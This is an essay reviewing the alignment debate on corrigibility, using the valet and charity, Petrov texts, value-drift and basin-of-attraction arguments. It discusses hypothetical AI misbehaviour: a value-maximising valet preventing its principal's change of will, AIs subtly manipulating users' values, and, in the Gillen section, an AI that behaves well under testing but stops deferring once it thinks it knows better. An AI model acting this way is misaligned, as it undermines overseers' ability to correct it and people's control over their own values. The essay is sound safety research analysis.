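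Byrnes (2025), in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires*, gives a different reason to doubt that a rough human concept is enough. (AGI stands for artificial general intelligence.) He imagines an AI that learns somewhat like a brain and has come to see "corrigibility" as desirable. In an unfamiliar situation, an action may fit some of the word's associations very well and others badly. One of his examples is persuading an unhappy religious fundamentalist to give up their faith. A person would think it over and keep consulting their social instincts, but an AI without those instincts might settle the question almost at random or refuse to act.

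Byrnes also suggests why this danger is easy to miss. When people ask whether something counts as "helpful", they draw on their whole moral sense, so the concept seems to extend easily to new cases. An AI that has learned the concept may have nothing similar to draw on. A commenter pointed out that language models such as Claude Opus already reason in detail about somewhat unfamiliar moral cases, using intuitions they acquired in training. Byrnes answered a similar objection by saying that stories and discussions on the internet have made many strange-sounding cases familiar to these models.

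In a footnote to the fundamentalist example, Byrnes recommends Armstrong's *The limits of corrigibility* for more "edge-cases in what constitutes helpfulness". He uses only its examples, leaving aside its claim that strong corrigibility is part of value learning.

### How much the AI has to know about values

Armstrong qualified his third step in two ways. The AI might need to identify only a range of acceptable outcomes and aim for somewhere inside it. It might also work out that a person should value "what's hidden in this safe" without knowing what the safe contains. It would then know how the person's values depend on a piece of evidence, without knowing the values themselves.

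Armstrong thought the AI would still have to do "almost all the work" of establishing human values. This seems too strong for the billionaire's choice. Suppose a third charity scores 4 for thrift and 3 for results. It ranks below the first charity at every weight, so the valet can rule it out without knowing anything about w. Someone who only wants to protect the billionaire from clearly bad choices could stop there. His claim is more plausible for an AI making decisions about the distant future, where people may disagree about which outcomes are even acceptable.

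The safe example resembles the situation Christiano hoped for, in which an AI knows that its overseer wants it to learn more about their preferences. But a safe's contents stay the same however one opens it, whereas the billionaire's views about charity take shape as the valet teaches him. The valet therefore can't just wait to find out what those views are.

Byrnes (2026), in *Empowerment, corrigibility, etc. are simple abstractions (of a messed-up ontology)*, reviews several later attempts to judge an AI's influence without a theory of human values, which have had similar problems. Max Harms, who has tried to define corrigibility formally, suggested a stopgap in 2024: designers could compare a person's values with what those values would have been if the AI had done nothing, and penalise any difference. Harms acknowledged that this would discourage even a harmless talk about the history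 of philosophy. Byrnes objected that true factual information can also change what people want, though he later conceded that he might have overstated the problem. In the charity case, the billionaire has asked for his ideas to change, so the penalty would discourage the help he wants.

One could also compare with what the person would conclude on their own, given unlimited time and good conditions for reflection, which is much like Armstrong's idealised outcome. Byrnes thinks this is worth considering, but asks whether such reflection has a definite result and whether we would be happy with it. He also wonders whether an AI with this aim would be corrigible now, or whether the approach is really a form of value learning. His doubts support Armstrong's third step, at least for anyone who already accepts judging an AI by outcomes.

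### What corrigibility adds once values are known

If an AI knows R exactly, Armstrong's last step is hard to dispute. Christiano had already explained in his 2017 post on corrigibility why he didn't want to depend on that condition. Suppose an AI accepts correction only because it shares its overseer's long-term values and sees correction as a way to promote them. Then even a slight difference between their values would make them adversaries, and corrigibility would break down completely. Christiano thought the same could happen with an AI that infers values from human behaviour, because its method of inference will always be somewhat wrong.

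Suppose the valet's estimate of the billionaire's values is nearly perfect. By this estimate, the current will scores 100, and a change the billionaire is considering would lower the score to 97. A valet who maximises the estimate has a reason to prevent the change, and would have one even if the drop were smaller. A corrigible valet would let the billionaire make the change and treat it as a sign that the estimate was wrong. Corrigibility is therefore useful whenever an AI's knowledge of human values is good but imperfect, and designers are unlikely to achieve anything better than that.

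Armstrong was partly aware of this in his post, where he said that designers could add conditions to an AI that maximises human values, such as forbidding certain methods or leaving people some choice over their future values. These conditions would serve some of the purpose Christiano intended for corrigibility. But Christiano's argument shows only that such a safeguard would be valuable, not that an AI could know which influences to avoid in the charity case.

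### Moderate corrigibility

Armstrong noted the irony that he was himself working on weaker forms of corrigibility. He listed four techniques that might contribute to them. Designers could make an AI indifferent to certain results, so that it has no motive to manipulate people towards them. They could look for ways to detect and counteract its influence if it is too persuasive to trust. They could train it to give accurate and informative answers, which would also make Christiano's questioning more reliable. They could also use adversarial agents to reveal "hidden dark secrets" about an outcome, such as a danger that an otherwise corrigible AI failed to mention.

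In his 2026 review, Byrnes considers an indifferent AI, which gives people relevant information but has no opinion about what they end up wanting. He likes the idea in several respects but rejects it because he wants AI to explain new and difficult things, and he doesn't believe it can do that well without caring whether people understand. For example, a valet who didn't care what the billionaire learned about charities would be a poor teacher. What people believe also affects what they want.

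Armstrong wrote that his techniques could at best turn an AI's manipulation of a person from a goal-directed process into a random walk, and he did not claim that they solve the problem in theory. For example, if each of 400 conversations shifts someone's views by one unit in the same direction, their views move 400 units. If each shift is equally likely to go either way, their views typically end up about 20 units from where they started, because the distance grows with the square root of the number of conversations. The shifts also add up to less if people use the AI only for a short time, which suits the role Armstrong had in mind for moderately corrigible systems. He compared them to training wheels, serving as advisers and tools for working out human values and building an AI that can honour them.

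## Value drift and which influences on a person are acceptable

A valet who wants to keep the billionaire in control has to know which version of him to serve. In Armstrong's example, the billionaire is going senile, partly realises it, and asks the valet to help him decide as he would have in his prime. But he underestimates his decline and badly misremembers his younger self. The valet could defer to the man as he is, as he was, or as he remembers himself, and each version might write a different will. The same difficulty arises if the billionaire's mind is sound but his moods swing at random.

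Wei Dai noticed that this question also affects Christiano's basin of attraction, the idea that a roughly corrigible AI will correct its remaining mistakes about its overseer. If the AI can change the overseer, it matters which version of the overseer its corrections lead towards.

### The original user or the current one

In the comments under Armstrong's post, Wei Dai described an AI that tells Christiano he probably ought to value something, X, that he doesn't value now, and offers to go through the main arguments for and against. The AI is honest about what it is doing, but it overrates some kinds of moral argument and underrates others. It also tries to make its arguments easy to understand, which incidentally makes them very convincing. Christiano could question it for as long as he liked, get honest answers, notice nothing wrong, and still come away with a mistaken belief in X. Wei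 Dai added that X could also be a factual belief or a strategy.

If corrigibility means deferring to Christiano as he was before this conversation, there is no basin of attraction, because once he believes X, nothing pushes the AI back towards his earlier view. If it means deferring to him as he is now, the AI may keep improving its understanding of him, but the basin has become "a moving target which can be pushed around by the AI".

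As an invented example, suppose the AI halves its error about the user's views each month, while its conversations move those views by one point a month in the same direction. The error settles at two points, because each month the halving removes one point and the conversations add one back. By that measure the AI never leaves the basin, even though the user's views have moved 120 points after ten years.

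Christiano answered that he "definitely" meant the current user, and agreed that only this reading gives a basin. He also accepted that the AI can move the basin, as can the user and anything else in the world. He wanted the AI to influence people's values in the way they want, so that they are no worse off than if they had reflected in the ordinary way. He wasn't hoping for an AI that rules out moral error. People who have to settle a moral question in a hurry may get it wrong with or without help. When there is no hurry, a corrigible AI can be as cautious as they would be about irreversible commitments and value drift.

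Wei Dai was not reassured, because small errors in the AI's understanding of how the user wants to be influenced could snowball into large drift, with no obvious basin of attraction to prevent it. If a user had only a vague idea of how their values should change, the outcome would also depend on the AI's default tendencies, which is a general form of Armstrong's charity case. Wei Dai doubted that caution about values would work if other fields were advancing very fast. Wei Dai also denied asking for anything unrealistic, and wanted only an AI as competent at moral philosophy as at science and persuasion.

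Wei Dai then suggested that these problems are separate from making an AI corrigible, and that Christiano gave them a lower priority. Christiano agreed with all of this. He was more worried that AI would give people access to destructive technologies without making them better at coordinating, or give them access to further AI that existing alignment techniques don't cover. He saw weak moral competence as part of the broader problem that AI may be relatively better at tasks with rapid feedback.

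They still disagreed about the size of the problem. Wei Dai expected that once superintelligent AI exists, most or all human interaction will pass through it, and that this will have a much greater effect than any other change in communications. Christiano thought it plausible that changes in work, schooling, family ties and religion over the last few centuries had already altered people's values in ways they did not endorse, and by more than AI will. He added that an aligned AI would try to limit the disruption. Values do drift without AI, as he said, but schools and families have influenced people in many different ways, whereas copies of one AI could teach millions of people the same bias, so the copies' errors would be less likely to cancel out.

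In agreeing with Wei Dai, Christiano concedes that corrigibility by itself doesn't settle how an AI should influence someone whose values are still unformed, which is much of what Armstrong wanted to show with the charity case. Corrigibility is still useful, because an AI that is honestly mistaken about philosophy is much less dangerous than one that works against its user.

### An AI that declines to act

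In Armstrong's valet example, the AI's actions would determine the person's values whatever it did. Yudkowsky answered differently, saying that on his view of corrigibility, some situations contain no corrigible action, and all the AI can do is say so.

In a short post on 28 August 2018, Armstrong accepted that this made corrigibility immune to his earlier criticism. But he suspected it created a different problem, because a powerful AI affects the future in many ways and inevitably manipulates people as it does so. He found it hard to see how such an AI could stay corrigible and still do anything, though he left a proper analysis for later.

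The valet can at least decline to teach the billionaire, because the billionaire can find another teacher. Two weeks later, Armstrong described a case in which declining would also determine what the person does.

### Petrov's two texts

Stanislav Petrov was the Soviet officer who, in 1983, judged that a warning of incoming American missiles was a false alarm. In Armstrong's version, published on 11 September 2018, Petrov thinks the attack pattern looks unlikely and has decided not to inform his leaders. His corrigible AI asks whether he needs any advice, and he asks for documentation about malfunctions in computer detection. Petrov has only a few minutes, so the AI has to choose which introductory text to give him first, and it can predict the result of each choice.

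| What the AI does | What Petrov does |
|---|---|
| Gives him text A | Warns his superiors, which may start a nuclear war |
| Gives him text B | Does not warn them |
| Says that it cannot answer | Warns them, because the conversation has thrown his thinking off track |
| Never speaks to him (no longer possible) | Does not warn them |

One commenter suggested that the AI should predict what a calm Petrov would want it to do in such a situation, and then do that. This works only if a calm Petrov has a settled answer. Another thought the AI should say that its texts are inconclusive, because "I can't answer" would leave Petrov guessing why. That is sensible if the texts really are inconclusive, but it adds one more action with a predictable result.

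Christiano thought the AI should choose texts by whether they make true claims, engage Petrov's sympathies in a way he endorses, and get quickly to the point, because those are the features Petrov cares about. Petrov doesn't judge a text by the decision it will lead him to, or he wouldn't need to read it, and the AI shouldn't either. Christiano said he reflects the same way, by picking the process that seems best and endorsing the conclusion because that process produced it. In his view, someone who picks the conclusion first and then looks for reasoning that leads to it isn't deliberating.

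Armstrong replied that Petrov might have two underdeveloped preferences, say for human survival and for loyalty, and not have chosen between them. Whatever the AI does will then force a choice. He didn't think preferences about deliberation could settle this, because they are probably even less consistent than ordinary preferences. Preferences about those preferences are likely to be completely underdefined, "except in a few philosophers". The AI therefore has to pick a standard and impose it on Petrov. If neither of them looks at the outcome, Armstrong expected either a random walk or pressure from "hidden processes inside the definition" of corrigibility. He compared this to failed safety proposals that sound good locally but don't account for the possibility that they cause extinction.

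To illustrate his point, suppose text A is slightly more accurate and text B is slightly shorter. If Petrov has never considered how much accuracy he would give up to save a minute, the AI's weighting of accuracy against brevity determines whether his superiors hear about the missiles.

Christiano answered that Petrov does have views about which descriptions are accurate, useful and non-manipulative, and asked why anyone would think those views are undefined. He denied that he was appealing to higher-level preferences to escape contradictions among the ordinary ones. Petrov may prefer one option to another, but most prefer whichever option he would pick after thinking for a while. Christiano also rejected the comparison with a random walk, saying that people often think about a problem without knowing the answer in advance, and that the pressure they feel to get it right isn't hidden.

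This is convincing when the question is whether missiles are coming, because that has a right answer and accurate documentation should help Petrov find it. It is less convincing for the choice between survival and loyalty, because two accurate, concise and fair texts might lead him to different conclusions, and no fact would show which conclusion is mistaken.

Another commenter asked whether the problem came only from the AI's ability to predict Petrov. If the AI couldn't predict him, it could give him the more informative text, and the result would be no more of a random walk than if he had chosen the text himself. The commenter argued that predicting a choice doesn't remove it, since people can make choices even in a deterministic universe. The AI interferes only if it selects a text because of the decision that will follow, so it should ignore its prediction when selecting. Someone replied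 that this takes no sophisticated technology, because the AI can base its selection on other features.

*Knowledge, manipulation, and free will*, a later post that returns to Petrov, likewise argues that his free will shouldn't depend on how much somebody else knows. It contrasts the real incident with cases such as somebody giving him porridge that morning to determine his decision.

An AI that predicts Petrov's decision without aiming at it is not trying to steer him. But an AI that follows the commenter's rule might give him text A while knowing that a nuclear war could follow. Petrov would presumably want to know about that risk first, though telling him would also influence his decision in a way the AI could foresee.

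### How the exchange ended

In his last comment in the discussion, Armstrong tried to establish what they agreed on. He thought they both accepted that corrigibility makes sense between people in typical situations, and that thought experiments, such as giving someone more time to reflect, extend it to other situations. He thought they possibly also agreed that corrigibility isn't uniquely defined, but wrote that beyond this they had "a strong intuitive disagreement".

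Armstrong felt that no well-defined version of corrigibility would work for arbitrary agents dealing with humans unless it looked explicitly at what people's preferences will become and tried to minimise any rigging of that process. This is why he kept coming back to outcomes. He was pessimistic because he had found other intuitive concepts, such as "low impact" (an AI that changes little in the world), very hard to scale up without considering human preferences.

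Armstrong knew this invited an obvious objection, since he had argued that human preferences are full of contradictions. He answered that somebody has to resolve the contradictions, and that he expected a better result from resolving them explicitly, across all of a person's preferences, than from resolving only those about corrigibility. If the preferences about corrigibility included enough of the others to make the AI safe, he doubted that "corrigibility" was still the right word.

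Finally, Armstrong asked Christiano to give an example of a setup with some corrigibility-like features, rather than a general setup and the claim that corrigibility would solve its problems. Christiano did not reply in the thread. The request was reasonable, because Christiano had given a rule for choosing between texts but had not described a system that would follow it.

Earlier in the same thread, Christiano had written that he understood Wei Dai's position and thought they disagreed about how much value drift matters compared with alignment. He said he might change his mind, especially if he became more optimistic about alignment. He added that if Armstrong's position was different from Wei Dai's, he did not yet understand it. The positions did differ, since Wei Dai thought an AI could be corrigible and still let a person's values drift, while Armstrong thought the gaps in people's preferences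 left corrigibility itself without a definite meaning.

Armstrong and Christiano each later worked on the part of the problem he considered central. In 2019 Armstrong published a research agenda for combining a person's partial and conflicting preferences into a single utility function, guided by the person's meta-preferences. Christiano turned to eliciting latent knowledge (ELK), the problem of getting an AI to report honestly what it knows, for instance that somebody has tampered with a sensor. In a comment that Jeremy Gillen quotes in *The corrigibility basin of attraction is a misleading gloss* (2025), Christiano guessed that ELK and corrigibility have the same core difficulties, but that ELK makes it much clearer what people want from the AI. A solution to ELK would expose a valet who hides photographs, but it would not determine which lesson about charities an honest valet should give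 first, a question closer to the one Armstrong's agenda addresses.

### Later challenges to the basin

In 2018 Wei Dai worried that an AI might distort its user's values. *A broad basin of attraction around human values?* (Wei Dai, 2022) starts from the possibility that those values are already distorted. People may give too much weight to a contemporary ideology, avoid arguments against their moral beliefs, or choose advisers who agree with them. They may also make innocent mistakes about which new experiences or changes to their own minds are safe. The overseer and the corrigible AI together then amount to an agent with a distorted version of the overseer's true preferences. Christiano's argument gives a reason to expect the AI to converge on the overseer's current preferences, but no reason to expect the combined agent's preferences to become less distorted.

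Wei Dai argued that to conclude a corrigible AI is safe, one seems to need a second broad basin of attraction, around human values themselves. If that basin exists, an AI that tries to learn human values directly could also start out slightly wrong and still end up with the right values. Christiano's reason for preferring corrigibility would then be much weaker.

Abram Demski guessed that such a basin exists if people are careful, but that it is very thin along some dimensions. Demski imagined a system that works out values roughly as people do and removes mistakes from its reasoning faster than it introduces them. Wei Dai doubted that humanity would be careful enough, and estimated that the equivalent of three full-time researchers were working on the relevant philosophical questions, which Dai called a generous overestimate.

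Another commenter defended Christiano's model by arguing that successive corrigible AIs all refer back to the same overseers, so it would be strange if every one of them made the same mistake. The commenter thought this could fail only if the AIs were nudging the overseers' preferences, which "would take a lot of backbending". But the lesson about charities and the honest but biased moral argument both nudge preferences in this way, even if the AI isn't trying to.

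Wei Dai's argument supports Armstrong's conclusion that long-term safety depends on an account of human values. But Dai assumes that people can be wrong about their true values, whereas Armstrong needed to assume only that those values have gaps. One commenter connected the two by suggesting that a person's "true values" can only mean what careful reflection converges on, so they remain underdefined if reflection doesn't converge.

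Gillen questions whether designers could move an imperfectly corrigible AI further into the basin by repeatedly testing it and fixing its faults. He compares the AI to a cargo ship that must survive an ocean storm after ten years of wear, but that its builders can test only on a lake. The builders will soon find the leaks, but they need a theory of how the ocean differs from the lake to know whether rusted bolts will hold in a storm. The AI's equivalent of the storm comes after it has helped to run many research projects, improved itself and thought deeply about why it does what it does.

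For example, an AI might seek the approval of an imagined overseer only when it believes the overseer knows more than it does. It would behave well in testing but stop seeking approval once it believed it knew more than its overseers. Engineers can train away any bad behaviour they see, but they may not know whether they have removed its cause or only taught the AI to pass the test. Gillen expects this process to fix the visible problems quickly and then stall, and considers it "near guaranteed to fail". Max Harms, whose plan for a corrigible AI had relied on the basin, came to accept the argument. Harms added that an AI might behave almost corrigibly but still need an almost entirely new design to become fully corrigible.

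The argument supports the warnings in Armstrong's first post about good behaviour that lasts only while an AI is weak and about repeated selection with an imperfect test. It gives little support to the charity case, because the danger Gillen describes is an AI that no longer wants to help.

A commenter gave the best reply, asking why there should be no middle ground. An AI in testing can only speculate about its future flaws, and an AI that has already changed its mind won't want to report them, but in between it might notice a problem and report it while it still wanted to help. Gillen conceded that this could happen, and that the AI with the imagined overseer, for instance, might see its lead over the real one growing and feel compelled to mention it. But Gillen expected most such changes to be sudden, because a mind usually realises all at once that it doesn't endorse a habit.

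The commenter answered that people often keep a habit long after they stop endorsing it, and that those who lose their religion usually do so in stages, with doubts along the way. Gillen thought the religious comparison was decent, likening the engineers to a pastor who tries to catch the doubts in time, and agreed that this sometimes works. By the end, Gillen was claiming only that an AI could change in many ways that are hard to catch, not that there was a strict dilemma. That is a good reason not to rely on the basin, but it falls well short of showing that failure is nearly certain.

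Another commenter argued that the process need not stall when people run out of ideas, because a nearly aligned AI would do more of the correcting itself as it became more capable. Gillen agreed that some flawed AIs would correct themselves, but thought the important flaws are those an AI would keep even after reflecting on them. The commenter's AI would also treat a correction as evidence about what people want, so it would stop deferring once it was confident that it knew better. The commenter was content with this as long as strong new evidence could still change the AI's mind. Gillen thought an AI that stops deferring in this way was never corrigible, because corrigibility is meant to let people correct an AI even when its designers have given it the wrong goals.
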